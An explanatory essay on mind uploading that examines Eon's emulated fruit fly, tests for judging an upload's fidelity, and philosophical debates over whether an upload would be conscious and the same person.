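Accounts of Eon's method differ on the role of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, with a score for doing well. Okezone's *Ilmuwan Sukses Ciptakan Replika Otak Digital Pertama di Dunia* (2026) reported that Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said the fly was not a reinforcement-learning policy imitating biology. But The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reported that Eon had used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces.

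According to Eon's own write-up, the connection strengths in the main brain model come from the connectome, not from training. The walking controllers were trained to imitate real flies. The team chose the links between brain and body by hand, and mentions reinforcement learning only as another way to set them. So Wissner-Gross was right about the brain, but the walk is a learned imitation of biology. The Transmitter was right that training produced the walk, but apparently wrong about the method. The mistake is easy to make because many developers use reinforcement learning to train imitation.

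Outsiders couldn't check the details at the time. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published code for the brain model, which was already public science, but not for the new link to the body.

### Where the 91% came from

The 91% figure matches the share of correct predictions from the 2024 Berkeley model of the fly brain, which Eon later connected to a body. As Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, those predictions were about individual neurons, such as which ones respond to sugar and which make a fly stick out its proboscis (feeding tube) when switched on. Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.

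So the number measures how well the wiring predicts what particular neurons do in the feeding and grooming circuits, not how accurately a virtual fly behaves. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, complained in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that Eon's write-up still hadn't explained the number.

The 91% figure is a little too high, even as a score for the brain model. Much of it comes from an experiment in which the researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time.

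| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model got 101 of the 106 types right, or 95%, which may be the source of the "95% accuracy" in the launch text that Human Progress reprinted. But only 14 of the types had any effect, so predicting no effect for every type would have scored 87%. The model found 10 of those 14, or 71%. Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84% when this experiment is left out.

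The model is still impressive, mainly because some of its correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and real flies behaved that way.

The researchers also tested the model with its connection strengths shuffled at random, a control that Eon's write-up doesn't report for the virtual fly. When they stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons, the feeding neuron fired in all 100 runs with the real wiring but in only one of 100 with the shuffled wiring. This is strong evidence that the fly's actual wiring matters in this circuit.

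### Whether uploading comes in degrees

Eon was open about many of the gaps. In the announcement, Andregg said that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so the team couldn't trace the real motor neurons, and that the simulated fly couldn't form long-term memories. Eon added that hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, that the simulation has only a handful of behaviours, and that its 15-millisecond steps may be too slow for some of them. The company also warned against treating it as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was not "a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

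Andregg defended using the word "upload". He told The Verge, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept", and said that there are different levels and this was an early one with many limitations.

He has a point. Linssen and Koene also treat fidelity as a matter of degree and expect companies to offer copies of different quality at different prices. There probably won't be a sharp line between a very good model of someone and an upload of them. But levels are only useful if they are defined, and the announcement didn't define them. If any model that contains real wiring counts as a partial upload, the 2024 model was one before Eon gave it a body. Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying fidelity, which would help.

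It's also hard to say which fly Eon uploaded. The wiring comes from one animal, the body shape comes from a scan of another, and the visual model is a general template trained on a task. The result is a simulation of some fruit fly behaviors. Calling a simulated fly an "upload" is mostly a matter of honest advertising, but a person who agrees to a destructive scan needs to know exactly what the company means by the word.

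### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington released *The digital sphinx* (2026), a deliberately absurd experiment in which they connected a model of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, to a virtual fly.

They fed signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, and added an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. They left the worm's wiring fixed and trained only the added network, using deep reinforcement learning to match the recorded leg movements of real flies. The fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between its legs.

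No biologist thinks a worm's brain contains instructions for walking on six legs, so the skill must have come from the training. The experiment therefore shows that lifelike behaviour does not prove that a copied brain is producing it. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain.

They didn't test that, though, and the reviewers of *The digital sphinx* asked them to. One reviewer suggested that the result might be specific to rhythmic behaviour. Worms wriggle rhythmically, so the trained network could have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in the worm's neurons to signals from the stepping legs, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. It might be much harder to make a worm's brain steer a fly by sight.

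The sphinx also differs from Eon's fly, because Eon set the fly's links by hand and used controllers that could already walk. But in both cases the ability to walk comes from outside the connectome, so we can learn almost nothing about the brain model from the walking.

The same problem came up in September, when hobbyists used the new connectome of the male fly to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault reports that the creator of one popular demo, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, admitted that it was overtrained on one track and failed on others. In other demos, the developers added so much training on top of the connectome that Mineault considers the connectome irrelevant.

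One reviewer of the sphinx asked how its creators would have known the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it to be. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard criteria for judging whether a model is meaningful. The six tests below would catch most likely failures, but some would be cruel to run on a person. None can show whether an upload is conscious, so the staff should assume a human upload might be.

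### Random wiring

The simplest check on a demonstration is to shuffle the copied brain's connections, which should stop it from working, and run it again in the same body and environment. If the researchers trained any part of the original system, they have to train the shuffled version for just as long. If the shuffled version performs as well as the original, the copied wiring wasn't responsible for the behaviour demonstrated.

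Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to Eon's virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon could have answered him quickly by running this control. The control matters even more when developers train the whole system. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used deep reinforcement learning to train a network with the fly's wiring to control a virtual body. Such a result should be checked against a rewired network of the same size, to see whether it learns as quickly and walks as well.

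Nobody should run this test on a whole human emulation, because a partly scrambled copy of a person might be confused, terrified or in pain. The less scrambled the copy was, the more of the person might be there to suffer.

A human upload would probably speak through software that turns neural activity into words. If that software includes a language model, it could produce fluent conversation from almost any input, just as the fly's controllers can produce a walk. Researchers should first test the software by feeding it random signals, which doesn't require running an upload. If it still chats about a grandmother's garden, the software can produce that conversation without her upload.

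### Predicted neural activity

An upload's internal activity should also match that of the original brain. To test this, researchers record a living brain, withhold some of the recordings from the people who build the model, and compare the model's activity with the withheld recordings. This detects models that produce the right behavior through the wrong internal processes.

Models of parts of the fly brain already do well on this kind of test. A model of the fly's visual system predicts the activity of 64 types of neuron and reproduces the results of more than two dozen earlier experiments, according to Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome*. For a whole fly, Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking the internal compass, a ring of neurons whose activity moves round as the fly turns. It also wants neural activity to match when the fly isn't doing a task. The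 2024 model would fail that second test because its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them.

Quite different models can match the same recordings, so Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests that interfere with the brain. Researchers would switch off the same neurons in the animal and in the copy and see whether both change in the same way.

Reading a human upload's neural activity is harmless, since the computer already calculates it. Getting a recording of the original brain to compare it with is harder. The best implanted probes record only several thousand neurons, and few people would have brain surgery just to provide a baseline. Scalp electrodes are safe and cheap, but their recordings would reveal only large faults, such as seizures or missing sleep rhythms. If someone died before anyone made a recording, there would be no record of their own brain activity to check the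 upload against.

Switching off neurons in a running human emulation could cause seizures or panic, so researchers should do it only in animals or in small pieces of a human model.

### Unfamiliar situations

A model can do well on the tasks its builders prepared it for and fail on a new one, as the Beat Saber fly did. An earlier article on brain simulation in The Transmitter noted that most published connectome models had predicted simple functions that scientists already understood from recordings. A better test uses situations the builders have never seen, with the predictions written down beforehand. Researchers could test a fly model on an unfamiliar combination of smells, wind and obstacles, and compare its behavior with that of real flies in the same conditions.

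One of the easier tests to run is to compare how a person and her upload do the same kinds of task. Before the scan, she could solve puzzles, play bargaining games and give her opinion of some short stories, and someone outside the laboratory could keep the results sealed. The upload would then do new versions of these tasks, because a good copy would remember the old ones.

The tasks should be ones a volunteer would happily do in an ordinary psychology experiment. It is unnecessary and unkind to stage a fire to see whether the upload reacts as the original would have.

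### Learning

The staff check the learning rules by teaching the upload something and testing it after a minute, a day and a week. They use different delays because a brain can hold a phone number for a minute through continuing activity, but remembering it the next week requires lasting changes. An upload that passed only the first test would probably have the right wiring but faulty rules for changing it. Eon's fly would fail because it has no such rules.

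A person can take this test safely. The material can be a list of words, a card game or the name of a new nurse, much as in a memory clinic. The staff must also check that the emulation itself is doing the learning. Speech software that keeps a log of past conversations could supply the nurse's name, so the staff should erase the log between sessions.

A bad result could still be distressing. An upload that can't form memories might wake up every morning believing that the scan had just finished. The staff should therefore begin with short sessions and stop if they see this.

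### Memories that belong to one individual

An upload that was just a good generic human with roughly the right personality could pass all the tests so far, but someone paying for an upload wants a copy of herself. Linssen and Koene point out that if the tracing software misses connections, the upload's memories could be lost or distorted, leaving it with something like amnesia for its earlier life.

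Researchers could use animals to test whether an upload preserves memories. They could train one fly to avoid the smell of bananas and another to avoid the smell of apples, then give both brains to a team that doesn't know which is which. Each copy should avoid the smell that its original was trained to avoid. Nobody would have to decode the memory from the brain map, because the copy's behaviour would reveal it. One pair could match by luck, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with many pairs. They couldn't test Eon's fly this way, because nobody had trained the original.

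A person could prepare her own test before the scan. She would write 40 questions about private events that don't appear in any diary, photograph or message, give each four possible answers, and leave them with someone she trusts. An upload that guessed at random would get at least half right only about once in 1,700 attempts.

Informed guessing is a bigger worry than random guessing. A chatbot trained on the person's emails might guess her answers quite well, and so might her sister, so both should take the quiz too, and the upload should clearly beat them. The quiz should include a few extra questions about events that never happened, to catch a system that invents memories. The person should also take the quiz twice, some months apart. If she agrees with her own earlier answers 90% of the time, it would be unfair to expect more of the upload.

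This is probably the most useful test for a human, and it's harmless if the questions avoid painful subjects. It also costs almost nothing, so anyone who signs up for brain preservation could write the questions now.

### Stability over months

An upload could pass every test in its first week and then slowly go wrong. Its synapses might keep getting stronger, or small errors in the calculation might add up. Linssen and Koene note that modellers often choose the length of each time step by rule of thumb, although it can greatly affect how a network behaves. Repeating the earlier tests every few weeks would catch this kind of drift. Some change is normal, so testers should compare how much the upload changes with how much healthy people change over the same period.

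Researchers could start several emulations from one scan of an animal's brain, run each with a different time step, and see whether they diverge more than the brain's own noise would explain. Doing this with a human scan would create several people just to test the simulation's numerical accuracy.

A human upload would have to live through months of testing. Running the emulation faster would shorten the wait for the staff but not for the emulated person. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring months of stable results in mice, and then in an animal with a larger brain, before anyone starts a human emulation. Linssen and Koene also recommend a minimum set of standard tests, which would stop a company from choosing only the ones its product passes.

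Anyone who agrees to a destructive scan should decide in advance whether the staff should pause a failed upload, try to repair it from the stored scan, or stop it for good. The person should also say how much the upload's own wishes count, because a damaged copy may be unable to decide, and a healthy one may disagree with the original's instructions.

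## Judging whether an upload would be conscious

An upload could pass all of these tests and still have no experiences. It could remember its childhood, learn the new nurse's name and wince at bad news without feeling anything. Philosophers use "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee or the ache of a headache. If uploads have no qualia, someone who agrees to a destructive scan dies, and the upload feels no pain even when it complains of a headache.

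Most people who expect uploads to be conscious think experience depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, not on what they are made of. The best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment about gradually replacing the parts of a brain. Some people also hope to survive uploading by having their own brains replaced this way.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a principle he calls organizational invariance. It holds that two systems have the same experiences if they are in matching states and share a functional organization in enough detail to fix everything they would do. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs.

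Chalmers assumes the opposite and tries to derive something absurd. Suppose a silicon robot has exactly his functional organisation but no experiences.

1. Surgeons could turn Chalmers into the robot in small steps, each time replacing one neuron with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did.
2. His behaviour would never change, because every chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced.
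3. He is conscious at the start and the robot isn't at the end, so along the way his experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. Sudden vanishing is implausible. A single neuron would switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If experience fades, there is someone in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe praises the bright red uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise but hears a distant rumble.
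6. Joe is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way to find out. That is implausible too.
7. So the robot probably has experiences after all.

This "fading qualia" argument leaves open whether the robot's experiences are the same as the original's. The robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule this out, he divides the path from himself to the robot into ten stages. Nobody can get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable jumps, so at least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably in experience, although they differ in only a tenth of the brain. He then imagines surgeons installing a silicon copy of that tenth as a backup, with a switch. Each time they flip it, the person's experience of an apple on the desk changes between red and blue. But his functional organisation stays the same, so he never notices or mentions the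 change. Chalmers finds these "dancing qualia" even harder to believe in than Joe's fading qualia.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that a chip can do everything relevant that a neuron does. If no chip can, there is no such robot for the principle to apply to.

Chalmers also assumes that what people believe depends on how their brains function. John Searle, a philosopher who rejected the idea that a program could be a mind, imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be producing this panic, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle would be unlikely to attribute it to the chips.

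Chalmers's argument depends most on the assumption that rational, conscious people are generally right about their own experiences. He presents this as an observed fact, not a logical truth, and accepts that his argument isn't a proof.

An upload also differs from the robot because it is a program, not a set of chips wired together like neurons. Chalmers bridges this gap with more small steps. He replaces the neurons with tiny clerks who follow rules, then gradually combines the clerks' jobs until one clerk does all the work and keeps a written record of every neuron's state, which is roughly what a computer does when it runs an emulation. For uploading, this part of the argument deserves the most scrutiny, although most discussions concentrate on the chips.

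The argument has a small gap, because it doesn't cover emulations that run much slower or faster than a brain. Surgeons can't connect a brain to a circuit that runs a hundred times faster, so the switch can't show that such an emulation would have the same experiences. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed the experiences, which seems right.

### Where critics break it

Several critics deny that people would notice a change in their experience. Schwitzgebel (2010) argues in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that introspection could miss a real change, so dancing qualia wouldn't be absurd. Mogensen (2025) says in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now considers the fading qualia argument the stronger of his two.

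The philosopher Ned Block objects that the fading version begs the question by assuming that Joe is unimpaired. Some blind people insist that they can see, a condition known as Anton syndrome. Chalmers sets these cases aside because he thinks the patients' reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. But his only ground for calling Joe unimpaired is that Joe functions just like the original, and if Joe's reports about his experience are all wrong, something in him has arguably failed. This is a good objection because the evidence that people judge their experiences well comes from people with ordinary brains, and nobody knows whether it applies to someone who is half silicon.

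In Mogensen's own reply, Joe is never both conscious and badly wrong about what he feels. If experience is a pattern of brain activity, then as the chips accumulate, it becomes less and less clear whether Joe's activity still counts as brain activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that is gradually replaced with gold. At some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue, but it never becomes a bronze statue of someone else. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the vivid experience, but he never definitely has a dim one.

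This reply has two drawbacks. First, it requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers find unintelligible, though Mogensen points out that evolution from single cells to humans was gradual and that a sharp boundary would be hard to believe. Second, it requires that one part of experience cannot disappear while the rest remains. Otherwise, surgeons could replace only the neurons for vision, and Joe would still hear the crowd but see nothing, while insisting that he saw everything.

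Mogensen shows that someone who already thinks consciousness is a biological process can keep that view without accepting anything absurd, but he doesn't try to show that the view is true. The replacement argument therefore still supports the claim that uploads would be conscious, but less strongly than Chalmers thought in 1995.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle objected that simulating a process doesn't produce it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) lists the usual examples: a simulated hurricane doesn't make the computer windy, and a simulated stomach doesn't digest lunch. In his best-known argument, the Chinese Room, Searle imagined a man in a room who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it perfectly by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. Searle concluded that running the right program isn't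 enough for understanding.

Chalmers replies to the Chinese room argument that the man only moves symbols around, and that any mind or experiences would belong to the whole system rather than to him. In a comment on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a reader answers the comparison with a simulated hurricane by pointing out that a simulated calculator really does add. Rain requires a particular physical result, while addition requires only the right pattern of steps, and the hurricane example can't show which kind of process consciousness is.

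*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) makes the same point with photosynthesis. A graphics chip running a model of a chloroplast doesn't respond to light as a leaf does, so it isn't photosynthesising. Whether a brain model would similarly lack consciousness depends on whether consciousness arises from the brain's chemistry or from a coarser pattern of causes and effects.

Kanai and Ma accept that many simulations would not be conscious. A giant lookup table could give all the right answers without any of the internal processes that produce them in a brain. They require the computer's internal states to be real, causally effective parts of the machine. Changing one of those states should change the others as it would in the brain. An emulation might meet this standard where a chatbot imitating the same person would not. Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to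 a simulation that meets the standard has to identify the structure it lacks. Searle held that brains have causal powers that programs don't, but he never identified those powers.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, does identify a missing structure. Its supporters start from features that they think every experience has, such as being unified and being one specific experience out of many possible ones. They infer that a physical system must have a high degree of causal power over itself to have those features. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, a system's present state limits what its past could have been and what its future can be. The theory's measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of this constraint comes from the system as a whole rather than from its parts taken separately.

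Φ depends on a system's physical connections, not on the program it runs. Vast numbers of neurons in the cortex feed back on one another. Each transistor in a conventional chip interacts with only a few others, so by this measure the chip is many tiny systems rather than one large one. Tononi and Christof Koch concluded in *Consciousness* (2014) that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing".

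*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a standard computer that simulates a simple integrated system. The computer reproduces what the system does, but its own cause-effect structure is quite different. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three systems that count coins in exactly the same way but have different structures and so, according to the theory, different experiences or none.

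The theory allows silicon to be conscious, because a machine whose components physically affected one another as neurons do could have a high Φ. Supporters of the theory could therefore accept the early stages of Chalmers's argument, in which chips replace neurons one for one. They would have to object later, when the clerks merge into one, because that changes the physical structure but not the functional organisation. They would then have to accept that experience fades or vanishes at that stage without anyone noticing.

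*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Chalmers asked why an ordinary computer wouldn't count as conscious at some level, since integrated information theory requires researchers to search every subsystem and every level of description for the highest Φ. The toy model is a partial answer, but it is far simpler than a data centre running a brain.

The larger problem is testing integrated information theory. According to *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), no experiment can disprove the theory once someone accepts its axioms and Φ as the right translation of them, because every result would be interpreted using the theory itself. Φ alone is therefore not a good enough reason for a patient to turn down an upload. But no experiment on an upload's behaviour could disprove Chalmers's principle either.

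### Whether a mind needs a living body

Other critics think an upload would lack consciousness because it wouldn't be alive. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. In an interview for Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, he points out that neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism too. An emulation would then be larger and need more computing power, but that doesn't show that it couldn't be conscious.

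Schwitzgebel separates two versions of the biological view in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness*. In the first, living processes give brains abilities that ordinary computers will never match in practice, so an upload would fail its tests. In the second, an upload could behave perfectly but would lack some fine-grained process that consciousness requires. Schwitzgebel thinks Searle can be read this way.

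In Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger defends a strong form of the view that computers can't match living things. The essay, also published as *The Cyborg Myth*, is based on a talk he gave in February 2026. He puts the probability of uploading ever making people immortal at "basically zero". His main target is the replacement argument, which he compares to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one at a time. He argues that a new plank can take over from an old one because a plank has a fixed job, whereas what a neuron does depends on its history, its neighbours and the chemicals around it, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

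Jaeger argues that no computer could have the organisation of a living cell. A cell makes the proteins that maintain the conditions its proteins need to fold, so each process depends on the others to exist. A computer's software can't rebuild its own hardware in this way. He also says that no model can capture all of a cell's possible futures, because the cell keeps regenerating the rules it follows.

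Some of Jaeger's objections don't apply to Chalmers's argument. Jaeger says the replacement argument assumes that neurons communicate only by standard electrical pulses, but Chalmers's chips also take in and release chemicals, and he would replace the brain's non-neuronal cells too if they mattered. Jaeger also objects that every swap would interrupt a living process. In the "dancing qualia" version of the argument, though, the chip can run alongside the neurons before it takes over, so the swap need not interrupt anything.

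Jaeger's point about open-ended cells is stronger, but it mainly challenges whether a perfect copy can be built, not whether that copy would be conscious. He grants that scientists can simulate how a cell behaves, just not everything it could ever do. An upload only needs to do something the original might well have done, and if the possibilities it lacks matter, months of testing should reveal that. If they never affect its behavior, Jaeger needs a separate reason to think that only self-manufacturing things can have experiences. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

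Both critics acknowledge some uncertainty. Jaeger says that biological naturalism needs more empirical support and that minds with alien chemistries may exist. Seth told Nautilus that he thinks simulating a brain isn't the same as building a conscious system, but added that he "might be wrong".

### What experts said in 2025

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people how likely it is that digital minds are possible in principle, defining a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median answer was 90%, and the most common was 100%.

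Caviola and Saad recruited a non-random sample through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations and their own contacts, and by approaching people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Most had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the forum LessWrong, communities where people tend to take digital minds seriously. Caviola and Saad warn that this may have pushed the numbers up.

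For comparison, about 36% of philosophers of mind in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, more than any rival view but well short of a consensus. The two figures measure slightly different things, because someone can doubt that consciousness simply is a functional state and still, like Chalmers, expect a functional copy to be conscious.

The respondents were more confident about brain simulations, including whole brain emulations, than about other kinds of system.

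| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning system | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 85% | 10% |

The median probability that nobody will ever create a digital mind was 20%. The 15% for brain simulations mostly reflects how slowly emulation is progressing compared with AI, so it isn't a reason to doubt that an upload would be conscious. The 88% is more relevant, but it is the probability that *some* brain simulation could have experiences in principle, not that a particular upload would be conscious. A respondent could answer 100% and still doubt that a program running on ordinary chips would have experiences.

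The public may be harder to persuade. Caviola and Saad describe an earlier study in which participants imagined a future where all relevant experts considered certain human-like systems, such as whole brain emulations, definitely conscious. Most participants still doubted that the systems would have much experience. Lawmakers who recognise emulated people on expert advice would probably face opposition.

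### Why asking the upload doesn't help

An upload asked whether it is conscious will say yes, because the original person would have said yes and the emulation reproduces the processes behind that answer. If it hesitated or said no, that would be a reason to suspect a fault in the copy.

The views in this debate do disagree about some things that people could observe or choose.

| View | Would an emulation behave normally? | Conscious on ordinary chips? | Conscious on chips wired like neurons? |
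|---|---|---|---|
| Functional organisation is enough (Chalmers) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical causal structure matters (Tononi) | Yes | Hardly at all | Possibly |
| Brains have biological powers that programs lack (Searle) | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Living cells do things computers can't (Jaeger) | No | No | No |

Suppose a woman gives these views probabilities of 50%, 15%, 15% and 20%, in that order. An upload on ordinary chips then behaves normally through years of testing, which is strong evidence against the last view. If she drops that view completely, the probability that the upload is conscious rises from 50% to 50/80, or about 63%. It stays at 63% if the upload tells her it is conscious, because all three remaining views predict that answer. The same applies if the upload weeps or writes poems about the colour red.

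Chalmers notes that there is no point in performing the switch experiment, because everyone knows that the subject will report no change. But he also says that the report would be evidence "hard to seriously dispute", which can't be right if his opponents predict the same report. For the same reason, doing the swaps, as Jaeger challenges people to, would show only whether the patient still behaved normally, not whether experience survived. A cautious person couldn't find out by having a small part of her own brain replaced first either, because she would say that everything looked the same whether or not it did.

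A conscious upload would have its own experience as evidence that it is conscious, but it couldn't share that evidence with anyone else. So a person considering a destructive scan has to judge the theories of consciousness beforehand, because earlier uploads can't settle the question for her. She should be wary of any company that offers interviews with contented uploads as proof.

She can improve her chances a little by choosing the right hardware. A machine with physical connections like a brain's would satisfy Chalmers and might satisfy Tononi. If the machine would be conscious on Tononi's theory, then by the woman's probabilities an upload that behaved normally on it would have a 65/80, or about 81%, chance of being conscious, instead of 63%. Nobody has built such a machine big enough for a human brain, but she could have her scan stored and leave instructions not to run it on anything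 else.

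## Judging whether an upload would be the same person

Suppose the woman chose the right hardware and her upload is conscious. It wakes up, remembers her childhood and asks for her grandson. She may still be dead, because the laboratory may have made a new person with her memories.

An upload could be a perfect likeness of someone and still be a different person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has exactly the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and left the twin unharmed, Chalmers would still be dead. Philosophers call the two men qualitatively identical, because they share all their qualities, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them. Someone who agrees to a destructive scan to go on living needs the upload to be numerically identical to her, or at least to give her whatever makes survival worth wanting.

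### Three views of survival

On the bodily view, a person lasts only as long as a particular physical thing does. Most supporters think that thing is the living organism, and a few think it is the brain.

On the psychological-continuity view, a person survives if someone in the future has memories, intentions and a character that come from hers through the right chain of causes. Supporters disagree about which chains count. The narrow version requires the same brain throughout, so a person would not survive destructive scanning. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, including a scan and a computer file. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, considers the narrow version the nearest thing philosophers have to a standard view.

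On the further-fact view, someone could know everything about the bodies and minds involved and still not know which person is which. The philosopher Richard Swinburne, for example, thinks identity depends on something like a soul. Nobody could check whether a soul had moved to a computer, so this view rarely gives a definite answer about uploading.

In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 17% a biological one and 12% a further-fact view. Asked about a machine that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38% called this survival and 31% called it death. Supporters of psychological views favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of biological views favoured death by 70% to 12%. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, report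 a later survey in which 40.1% of philosophers chose death and 35.2% survival. McKenzie and colleagues also surveyed 22 people who work in brain preservation, and found that 73% at least leaned towards thinking emulation would be genuine revival, while 23% leaned against.

| Case | Bodily view | Psychological view, wide version | Further-fact view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan, one copy | She dies | She survives | Nobody can tell |
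| Scan that leaves her alive | Only the original is her | Supporters disagree | Probably the original is her |
| Destructive scan, two copies | She dies | Neither is strictly her, but both may give her what matters | At most one is her |
| Gradual replacement | Depends on which physical thing has to last | She survives | Nobody can tell |

### A destructive scan with one copy

Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller steps into a booth on Earth and presses a button, and a scanner records the state of every cell and destroys the body. The machine sends the record by radio to Mars, where a replicator builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy remembers pressing the button and even has the cut from that morning's shave. An upload would be a program instead of a new body, but if the program is conscious, it raises much the same puzzle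 about whether the copy is the original person.

The traveller who steps into the booth survives on the wide psychological view but dies on the narrow one, because the brain that carried his mental life is gone. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, also concludes that the traveller dies, but his argument is about the body. A human body replaces nearly all its atoms over the years, but it can't replace them all at once and still be the same body. He thinks people are material things, so they can't be sent by telegraph any more than a stone, a shoe or a dog can.

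Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that the person would have to stop existing in the skull and start again in a computer without crossing the space between. They say material things can't have such gaps. Olson agrees that uploading fails but admits he can't understand their argument. A gap alone doesn't seem to rule out survival. If a watchmaker takes a watch apart and reassembles it a week later, most owners would say they got the same watch back. But the watch keeps its parts, while the upload has none of the brain's, so the lack of any material link is a better reason for doubt than the gap.

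One reply is that information travels from the brain to the computer, and that a person is a pattern of information. Olson answers that patterns can't change. If someone rearranges chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square pattern doesn't become round. People do change when they wake up or fall asleep, so a person can be at most an instance of a pattern. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects, in which case one person could have many instances, as a book can have many copies.

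A supporter of the wide view can compare a person to a statue instead of saying that people are patterns. If a sculptor replaces a clay statue's arm, the same statue now consists of partly different clay. Similarly, a person might consist of an organism now and part of a computer later. Olson objects that this doesn't explain how anything material could survive losing all its matter at once. He's right, but his own argument assumes that people need material continuity, which the wide view denies. Neither side has an argument that should persuade someone who starts from the other's premise.

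### A scan that leaves the original alive

Chalmers gives an argument for pessimism that starts with a harmless scan:

1. A laboratory scans Dave without hurting him and starts an upload. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. BioDave is Dave, and DigiDave isn't.
2. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the body survives, he isn't Dave when the scan destroys the body either.
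3. So Dave doesn't survive a destructive scan.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci similarly argues that if a laboratory can create the upload and leave the original person unharmed, the upload is a duplicate, and killing the original can't turn it into a continuation. According to IEET, which published an account of his debate with Chalmers, people want uploading to preserve their own stream of conscious experiences. On Pigliucci's view, destructive uploading would end that stream and start another.

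In Parfit's more uncomfortable version of the case, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he will die within days while his replica lives on. Parfit thought that having the replica live on was about as good as ordinary survival, though few people in the traveller's position would find that easy to believe.

Someone who thinks a person can survive destructive uploading can reject the argument's second step. On the closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. That is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he doesn't. But then whether the upload is Dave depends on what happens to a separate body. If the scanner fails to destroy the brain, DigiDave is not Dave, even though nothing about DigiDave himself is different.

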